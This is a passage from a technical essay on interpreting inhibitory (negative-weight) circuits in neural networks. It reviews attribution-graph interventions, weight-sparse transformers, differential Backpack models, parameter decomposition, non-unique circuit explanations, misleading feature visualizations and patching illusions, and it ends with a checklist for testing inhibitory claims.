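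Each random intervention amplified some features and reversed others, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage random removal alone would do. But the same issue affects many tests of attribution graphs, which push features far outside their normal range. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several layers and report the one where the intervention has the largest effect. A fair random control would need to choose its layer the same way, just as Birardi and Paulo used the same search to find the best strength for their random features.

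It also helps to test features by both suppressing and amplifying them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked a language model to group the features in graphs from Gemma-2-2B. They gave it descriptions of the features, the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. For 97 of 100 questions about US states and countries, like the one about Fort Wayne, the language model found a group for the intermediate step, such as Indiana. Setting this group to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. Random damage could easily explain the decrease but not the increase. However, the method ignores the edges between features, so it could put features with opposite effects in the same group, which would be a serious drawback for studying inhibition.

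So a drop after an intervention is weak evidence for a specific inhibitory circuit unless random features produce a clearly smaller drop. When the model was asked about Michael Batkin, activating the "known" features removed the apology, as expected if they inhibit refusal, and the model named a sport. But other features were already raising the scores of sports, so anything that disrupted the apology might have led the model to name one. A control would be to activate the same number of random features in the same layers, at the same strength, and count how often the model named a sport instead of apologising.

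The question about Karpathy provides better evidence, because the "can't answer" features became more active when the researchers suppressed the features thought to inhibit them. General damage is less likely to raise the activity of the particular features that the graph picked out, though it could if it weakened the model's recognition of the name, since refusal is the default. Random controls would therefore be useful here too, and should measure how often the model refuses as well as how often it stops naming the wrong paper.

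## Language models built so that their weights can be read

In the cases so far, researchers studied trained networks as they were, and some had readable weights while others did not. Researchers can also try to make weights readable, either by restricting a language model while it trains or by splitting a trained model's weights into simpler pieces.

### Setting almost every weight to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if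 a later training step made it large enough.

Removing weights during training addresses the many small weights that remained unexplained in the curve circuit. Deleting such weights from a finished network may damage it, but a network that loses them during training can learn to work without them. Limiting a neuron to a few connections also makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many other units.

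An informal post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, claims that the method guarantees sparse interactions with "no interference weights". That seems too strong, because it would follow only if every neuron represented exactly one feature. Gao and colleagues report that in harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several units that also do other things. Sparsity therefore reduces the number of weights that can cause interference, but may not eliminate it.

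To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They then trained an on/off switch for each node to keep both the error and the number of nodes low. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single number read from or written to the residual stream. The usual target was an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right token a probability of 86 per cent. At the same target, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

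A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training data instead of going to zero. A node that lowers some score by a steady amount keeps doing so after the program has "deleted" it, so a circuit can depend on constant inhibition that its diagram leaves out.

### A circuit with nine weights

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. An early MLP layer writes to two channels of the residual stream. Channel 985 is positive on either kind of opening mark, and channel 460 is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses channel 985 to find the opening mark and copies the value of channel 460 to the current position. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

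The numbers in this example are invented. The head gives 0.9 of its attention to the opening quotation mark, and the value it copies connects to the score for a double mark with a weight of 2 and to the score for a single mark with a weight of −2.

| Opening mark | Channel 985 | Channel 460 | Copied value | Score for double | Score for single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
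| Single | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

The weight of −2 lowers the score for a single mark in the first row and raises it in the second, so calling it inhibitory would be misleading. Which end of channel 460 counts as positive is also arbitrary, as it is for other directions in the residual stream. Only the sign of a whole path is fixed, such as the path from a single opening mark to the score for a single closing mark. With so few weights, it is easy to multiply the signs along a path, but the sign of each weight still has no meaning by itself.

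If this reading is right, reversing channel 460 at the opening quote mark should make the model choose the wrong closing mark. In a similar experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of a dense model. When they shifted the sparse model's quote-type channel from double towards single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability for a single mark rose steeply. As in the tests on Gemma-2-2B, producing a particular new answer is stronger evidence than suppressing the original one.

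The circuit's main components have 41 edges, so the other 32 must matter elsewhere, if they matter at all. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data. The description also treats the head's query as a constant. When the researchers fixed the query this way on ordinary code, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The simplification therefore loses a little under a fifth of what the head contributes.

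### Predicting a mistake

The circuit for closing nested lists was a more demanding test. The model has to predict whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. According to the researchers, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and another compares this average with a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold for a nested list is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list. Two among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one among 10, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment also led the sparse model to close a flat list twice, as expected from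 reading its weights.

This circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without first knowing the task.

A follow-up post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Pruning searches for a small set of nodes that can do the task, but the intact model may do it differently. Gao and colleagues say that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. The bracket mistakes are more convincing evidence that the circuits match the model, because they occurred in the unpruned model.

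### How many single weights have a describable role

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of the nonzero weights a person could understand without choosing a task first. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They tested each rule by keeping the weight active only where the rule applied.

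Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.001 of that increase, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else should recover very little. This check excludes rules that are too broad, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything. A weight passes if restoring it where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. For the last column, the average over ten new samples of text had to be reliably high.

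| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

For Pythia-70m, almost all the rules that seemed to work at first failed the strictest test. Measurement noise probably explains part of the difference between models, because a single weight in a dense model usually has an effect small enough for noise to hide. But the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

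These rules describe where a weight matters but not what it does there. Two weights of opposite sign could have the same rule, even if one raises the probability of a closing bracket and the other lowers it. So even the 15 per cent figure does not measure how many negative or positive weights anyone can fully explain.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers efficiently, but scattered non-zero weights prevent this. With a fixed total number of weights, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction, but the researchers have not exceeded tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing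 interpretability. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

### Word senses with signed weights

A much cheaper option is to leave most of the model dense and make only its last step readable. In a Backpack language model, each token has a fixed set of vectors, called senses, which are the same in every context. An ordinary transformer reads the text and decides how much of each sense to use. The output at position i is a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions j and the senses s:

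output(i) = sum of A(i, j, s) × C(j, s)

Here C(j, s) is sense s of the token at position j, and A is its weight. The model compares this sum with a vector for each vocabulary word to get the logits, with no layers in between.

In the original design, A comes from a softmax and is never negative, so context can ignore a sense but can't subtract it. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, use the difference between two softmaxes instead:

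A = P − λQ

P and Q each contain proportions that add up to 1, and the model learns a separate λ for each sense. The weights of one sense at one position therefore add up to 1 − λ. An ordinary attention head doesn't need this change, because its other matrices can already subtract what it reads.

The clearest example is the word "bank". In a sentence about a river, its financial sense has a weight of +0.33 and its river sense −0.10. In a financial sentence, the weights are +0.46 and −0.50. The model therefore subtracts the river sense much more strongly in a financial context, whereas in the original design the river sense's weight barely changes, from +0.07 to +0.06.

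In the river sentence, however, the model still adds the financial sense and slightly subtracts the river one, the reverse of what we would expect if the weights simply selected the right meaning. This may not be a mistake, since other words in the sentence also contribute to the prediction, but it means that "inhibiting the wrong sense" does not fully describe what the weights do. In a test on pairs of sentences, signed weights also showed no clear advantage in telling word senses apart, although Skianis and colleagues say models this small are too weak for the test to be conclusive.

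Measured by size, 45 per cent of the total weight is negative. Every sense takes both signs, with a negative share of between 26 and 61 per cent, so there is no separate group of inhibitory senses. These percentages depend partly on which way the sense vectors point. Reversing a vector and the signs of all its weights would leave every prediction unchanged but would turn a negative share of 26 per cent into 74 per cent.

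The sign of a contribution to a particular word's score does not have this problem. If the river sense raises the score of "river" by 2 at a weight of 1, a weight of −0.50 lowers that score by 1. The same negative weight raises the score of any word whose score the river sense lowers at a positive weight.

### What happens without the negative weights

To measure how much the model depends on inhibition, Skianis and colleagues set the negative weights in a trained model to zero and rescaled the rest so that each row kept its original total. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained without negative weights from the start reached 24.6. The researchers conclude that the excitatory weights and the senses had adapted to the subtraction performed by the negative weights. The damage was slightly smaller after words with many meanings than after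 words with one, so the inhibition must do much more than choose between meanings.

The rescaling makes the figure of 350 hard to interpret. If 45 per cent of a row's weight is negative, the positive weights account for 55 per cent and the original total is the difference, 10 per cent. To keep that total, every positive weight has to shrink to 10/55 of its size, or about 18 per cent. The test therefore removes most of the excitation along with all the inhibition. A useful control would shrink all the weights by the same factor but keep their signs.

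In the training comparisons, adding the two softmaxes gave only 28 per cent of the improvement over the original Backpack that subtracting them gave, so most of the benefit comes from subtraction. But another method for producing signed weights made 39 per cent of them negative, and its perplexity of 24.7 was no better than the original's, so having many negative weights is evidently not enough to improve the model.

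Signed weights also allow a new intervention. For 20 profession names, the researchers found the sense that most distinguished "he" from "she" and made its weights negative. At 170 million parameters, this reduced the average difference between the two pronouns by 39.7 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent when they only removed the sense. At 70 million parameters, intervening worked better on the original Backpack and disturbed other predictions less. The researchers can't explain the reversal.

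### Exact attribution and its limits

Because the output is a sum, each sense contributes exactly its weight times its effect on a word to that word's score. Skianis and colleagues removed the ten largest contributions one at a time at 300 positions in the text, and the score changed by the predicted amount every time. This result necessarily follows from the arithmetic. Nothing after the sum can compensate for a removed contribution, whereas backup heads do this in GPT-2 Small.

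They then added an MLP after the sum. The median error in the size of a contribution rose to between 43 and 48 per cent, and the ranking of the contributions also became less reliable. Perplexity improved by only 0.43, from 23.52 to 23.09, so at this size, making the last step linear raises perplexity only slightly.

The Backpack as a whole predicts text less well than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, with a perplexity of 23.52 against 21.09. But its sense vectors take up parameters that would otherwise go to six more layers, and a transformer with only as many layers as the Backpack scored 23.38, almost the same. With 350 million parameters, the Backpack still trailed an ordinary transformer of equal size, with a perplexity of 19.96 against 18.02.

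The exact account covers only the last step. We can say how much the river sense lowered the score of "river", but the weight of −0.50 comes from an eight-layer transformer that is as hard to read as any other.

### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model's behaviour and training alone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to an ordinary transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents, and a small remainder:

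W = U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + ... + remainder

Each subcomponent responds to activity along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. The subcomponents add up exactly to the original matrix, but so would countless other sets, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 9 − 4. The method searches for a set in which the model needs only a few subcomponents at a time.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. During training, the method weakens each subcomponent to a strength between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. This means a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The method chooses some strengths at random and others by searching for the combination that damages the output most. Further penalties favour low importances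 and subcomponents that the model rarely needs. The result used about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average, 205 of them were important at each position.

Reversing the signs of both U and V leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of either one has to be interpreted together with the other. This mattered when the researchers edited a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with an "o". The activity along V was negative at those positions, so they had to point U away from the direction for "o" to raise the score of "o". In some earlier decompositions, a single subcomponent also seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when the activity along V was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

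### Why one graph has 6 pieces and another 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main pathways behind this prediction. One runs through an early MLP layer and the last attention layer, and carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". Removing a subcomponent at the end of this pathway changes the top prediction to "his". The other starts from the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns in general.

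For "The prince lost", the main pathway from the noun was less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it, much as refusal is the default for unfamiliar names in Claude. The female pathway could override this default by lowering the score of "his" or by raising the score of "her" above it, so we would need to measure the score of "his" to know whether the pathway suppresses it.

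The number of subcomponents in the circuit depends on the pruning rule. The plain rule keeps a set of subcomponents if the model still predicts "her" when all the others are switched off together. The strict rule also requires the prediction to survive a search for the most damaging way to switch the others on or off, fully or partly. The plain rule kept 6 subcomponents for both the princess and prince prompts, while the strict rule kept 150 for the princess prompt and 160 for the prince prompt.

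An example with invented numbers shows how inhibition can cause this difference. One subcomponent adds 3 to the score of "her". A second adds 4 to the score of a rival word, "the", and a third subtracts 4 from it.

| Subcomponents switched on | Score for "her" | Score for "the" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | her |
| Only the one for "her" | 3 | 0 | her |
| The one for "her" and the one that raises "the" | 3 | 4 | the |
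| The one for "her" and the one that lowers "the" | 3 | −4 | her |

The plain rule needs only the second row, so it keeps one subcomponent and drops the other two, which cancel. The strict rule finds the third row, and to prevent that case the graph has to keep the subcomponent that lowers "the", though it can still leave out the one that raises "the". A plain rule can therefore delete inhibition together with the excitation it opposes, which makes the graph look simpler than the computation is.

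The princess results fit this. The table shows the probability of "her", depending on what happens to the subcomponents outside each graph.

| Graph | All others off | Others at random strengths | Most damaging strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The model is more confident with only six subcomponents than when it is intact, which suggests that the small graph leaves out parts that compete with the prediction as well as parts that support it. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the six subcomponents fail to suppress pathways that would predict other words.

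The comparison between 6 and 150 is not entirely fair, however, because the researchers also penalised the size of the small graph about 11 times as heavily. The pruning rule may therefore not account for the whole difference. Their example of closing an angle bracket is a better comparison, because the penalty there was only twice as heavy. The plain rule kept 14 subcomponents and the strict one kept 158, so the rule itself seems to matter a lot.

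The figure of 150 is not a definitive size for the circuit, because the search used for pruning took only four steps and a longer one might force the graph to keep more. The full decomposition is also sensitive to the length of the search. The average KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be undesirable, because a thorough enough search could exploit tiny amounts of interference in parts of the model that play almost no role. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

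They also did not work out what most of the 150 subcomponents do. If many of them lower the scores of rival words, switching them off one at a time should raise the score of a particular rival as well as lower the score of "her".

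## Tests of whether a plausible reading is the right one

The graphs with 6 and 150 subcomponents both preserved the prediction "her", so each passed its own pruning rule's test. A circuit that passes a test may not be the only one that can. In a very small network, researchers can try every possible circuit and count how many pass.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then explained the network in the two ways researchers commonly use.

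The first way starts by finding a circuit. The researchers listed the subsets of neurons and connections that link the inputs to the output, and ran each subset on its own. They counted a subset as a perfect circuit if it always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in a perfect circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A set of labels was valid if the neurons' activity always matched what the gates would compute. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each.

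The second way is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. The researchers did this for two of the many algorithms that compute XOR. To test a placement of the values, they replaced the activity of those neurons with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 placements that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

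They repeated this with other logic functions and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation of the first kind. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, but still many. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

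These tests are easier to pass than they look. In the hand-built XOR network, labelling h1 "or" is valid by this standard, even though that label predicts the wrong negative weight. Many of the valid labels might therefore fail if researchers also had to use them to predict the effects of editing weights.

### Two circuits that are each sufficient

A stricter test would not always leave one circuit, because a network may compute the same thing twice. Suppose that a network combines two ways of computing XOR:

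first half = h1 − 2h2

second half = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = 0.5 × first half + 0.5 × second half

In the first half, a unit that detects both inputs inhibits the output. In the second, each input inhibits the other's unit, like the two pathways for dog heads. An output above 0.25 counts as "yes".

| Change to the network | Output, one input on | Output, both inputs on |
|---|---|---|
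| None | 1 | 0 |
| First half removed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second half removed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the negative weight from h2 removed | 1 | 1 |
| Only the negative weights in the second half removed | 1 | 1 |

Each half gives the right answers on its own, so a search would find two perfect circuits that explain the inhibition differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, which is zero here. Neither explanation is complete. Someone who had found only the first half would predict that editing the second does not change the answers, but the last row shows that it does.

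*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which the evidence fits several explanations equally well. More targeted interventions help with overdetermination, as editing single weights does here. For underspecification, the paper proposes restricting which explanations are allowed, for example to simple ones.

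### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Choosing the smallest circuit does not guarantee a unique explanation, because several circuits may be equally small. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest a stronger requirement, taken from a theory called causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. In the example above, this would rule out both halves as complete explanations.

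Even then, a network could have correct explanations at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that changing the level of abstraction produces a different interpretation of the same circuit. "This unit detects dogs' heads" and a description of how it combines eyes, fur and snouts can both be true. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases and count only explanations that conflict.

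They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts what the network does and helps people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different entities but make the same predictions. The reply is convincing when the explanations agree about every intervention that matters. The two halves of the XOR example agree on every answer but differ on which edits will change the answers, so a person who wants to edit weights needs to know about both.

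Later studies suggest that larger models have the same problem, though their results differ on how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it found are not interchangeable. The first study varied the inputs and the second varied seven choices in the analysis, which may explain the difference. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

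A reading may also fail to carry over to another network that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. Under a strict test that involved replacing unit activity, the smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

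### Pictures that misname a neuron

A claim about a negative weight also depends on what the two connected neurons detect. Feature visualization is a common way to find this out, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it gives the wrong answer.

One of their circuits uses inhibition to do this. Let D be a unit that detects donuts, F a unit that detects feathers, and E a classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that feature visualization produces. With a large constant k, the circuit can have this form:

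B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, which silences B, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, which silences C, so the picture shows a donut. The researchers did this to the last layer of InceptionV1, so that every unit produced another unit's picture, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet50 produce almost the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

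Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original, unmodified InceptionV1. They took the pictures generated for units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and recorded the activity that each picture caused in earlier layers. In the first two thirds of the network, a generated picture and a photograph of the same class caused activity about as different as two photographs of different classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A picture generated for the "cat" unit therefore excites that unit by a largely different route than a photograph of a cat does.

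They also prove that knowing which inputs give a function's highest and lowest values is little help in predicting its other values. For neural networks in general, it is not even enough to tell whether the response to a new image will be closer to the highest or the lowest value.

This matters more for some readings than for others. Seven arguments support the reading of the curve detectors, and several of them need no optimised picture. The test on InceptionV1 also covered only pictures for the last layer. Readings of deeper neurons are more vulnerable to this problem, because researchers cannot easily draw their own test images for them. The images that Hamblin and colleagues generated to show what excites and inhibits a unit are also more vulnerable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest explanations, not to confirm them.

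### An intervention that uses a dormant pathway

Interventions seem safer than pictures, because they change what the network computes. But an intervention can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

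The output does not depend on h1. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

We can test which part matters with activation patching, which means running the network with x = 1 and replacing some of its activity with activity from a run with x = 5. We can patch a single hidden value or a direction that combines several.

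| What we patch | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction with equal parts of h1 and h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch has to raise h1 + h2 from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each. This moves h2 to a value it never has on any input, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judged by its output, this patch works as well as patching h3, although neither h1 nor h2 affects the output when the network runs normally.

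Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in the sentences about Mary and John. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. They searched its activity for a direction that represents which name came first. Patching that direction reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP slightly widened it. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the gap by 140.7 per cent, which reverses the model's preference, and by 127.5 per cent after the same correction.

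Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and argue that it had discovered something real about how the network represents information. They note that copying can also take the form x − x + x. The example network fits this description if we group its hidden values differently:

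output = (h1 + h2) + (h2 − h1) + h3 = x − x + x

On this view, the first term raises the output and the second suppresses it by the same amount. The patch changes the first term to 5 and leaves the second at −1, so the second no longer cancels the first.

Both descriptions fit the example exactly, because its hidden layer is linear and nothing marks h1 and h2 as the real units. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer on such a path in a language model would contain a pair of signals that cancel perfectly. Their view seems more likely for GPT-2. Still, the exchange shows that a claim about suppression between directions can depend on which directions someone chooses. This is less of a problem for claims about ReLU units, because relabelling the units cannot change the sign of a weight between them.

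Wu and colleagues also argue that the corrected test would reject even h3, the direction that does the copying, but it would not. They remove the part of h3 that cannot affect the output, which leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that patching this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. They write that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but rescaling gives 5. The test would not reject the misleading direction either, because the output depends on a single combination of the hidden values and both directions reduce to it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

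Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. A score based on logits can also exaggerate a small effect. If a patch lowers the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the gap between the two names but does not change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that closing almost half the gap with one component is substantial, because several components often share a task. In another experiment, they fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the second fact's answer.

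### Random circuits and random networks

Another way to check a reading is to measure how often a random one does as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits this way, two that programmers had written into models and four that researchers had found in trained models.

Three of the tests were strict. The circuit had to do the task as well as the model, removing it had to leave nothing that predicted the model's performance, and every connection in it had to be necessary. The two written circuits passed all three. The circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the second and third, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The circuits for the sentences about Mary and John and for choosing a later year passed none.

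Each of the last two circuits still imitated the model more closely than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, without making the imitation much worse.

In the Mary and John circuit, removing more connections sometimes made the imitation better and sometimes worse. Shi and colleagues cite the negative name movers as one cause. Some connections that seemed unnecessary may therefore have been inhibitory ones that were removed along with the excitatory ones they opposed, as in the small graph for "her".

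In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

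*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the mistake with a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, although correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these results. Other false findings remain after this correction, because they are stronger than chance but no stronger than those from a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same design and random weights.

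It is also easy to mistake a plausible reading of a negative weight for the right one. Suppose a person can think of a good reason for one in ten random pairs of features to inhibit each other. Among 200 strong negative weights, about 20 will then seem readable even if none of them has the meaning the person gives it. A simple control would mix in pairs from a shuffled network and have the person explain them all without knowing which are real. A reading that beats this control is better than chance, but another reading may still be better.

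### Readers that see only the weights

Language models can now try to read weights too, so a reader can be tested under controlled conditions. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text. Claude could not run the networks or use any tools, and the prompt did not name the images or the classes.

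One network had learned to classify CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles. In its last layer, seven hidden units had weights of one sign to all the vehicle classes and of the opposite sign to all the animal classes. Claude named the dataset correctly.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which changes their order but not what the network computes. Claude found the same split in its new place but named the classes in their usual order, and it got all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted wrong. For example, it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Claude said that it classified animal photographs and that its output for trees meant "frog". When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Claude became less confident but still guessed CIFAR-10 and did not notice the shuffling.

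Claude had read the signs correctly and supplied the meanings from memory. Human readers could do the same, since they usually know what a network was trained to do before they look at its weights. Ahmed tested one model, mostly with single runs, and following so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra can read and edit weights, and Ahmed's results don't refute this, since the two studies used different models and tasks. But hiding or reordering the labels is an easy test for any reader.

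### A checklist for an inhibitory claim

Suppose someone claims that negative weights from an early cup detector stop cups from triggering the full arch detector. In the earlier example of this circuit, the full detector has a weight of 1 from an early arch detector and −1 from the early cup detector. A strong arch produces a value of 1 in the early arch detector and 0.3 in the early cup detector, and a strong cup does the reverse. Five steps would test the claim.

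1. Predict before looking. Write down which images the negative weight should affect, and by how much. Setting it to zero should raise the output from 0.7 to 1 for an arch and from 0 to 0.3 for a cup, and do nothing for a flat colour. Write down what a rival reading predicts as well. If the weight responds to any busy image, a tangle of straight lines should inhibit the detector as much as a cup does.

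2. Edit the weight. Change nothing else, and measure the arch detector itself, because later components may hide the effect through self-repair. A partial edit is a sharper test than removal. Halving the weight to −0.5 should raise the output for an arch to 0.85 but leave it at 0 for a cup, whose sum would still be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The detector should start responding to cups only when the weight is weaker than −0.3.

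3. Compare with random edits of equal size. Remove other negative weights that are about as large and come from inputs that are about as active. If the response to cups rises more than it does after any of 19 random edits, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 20. That holds only if the researcher chose the weight in advance, since the best of 50 weights would probably beat 19 random ones anyway. The comparison matters because random changes can have large effects too, as when random features suppressed Gemma's answers better than the labelled ones did.

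4. Test inputs where excitation is present. A cup alone provides little excitation to cancel. If an image contains both an arch and a cup, and each early detector outputs 1, the full detector's sum is 0. Removing the negative weight should raise it to 1, a much larger change than the 0.3 for a cup alone. If the change is no larger, the reading is probably wrong.

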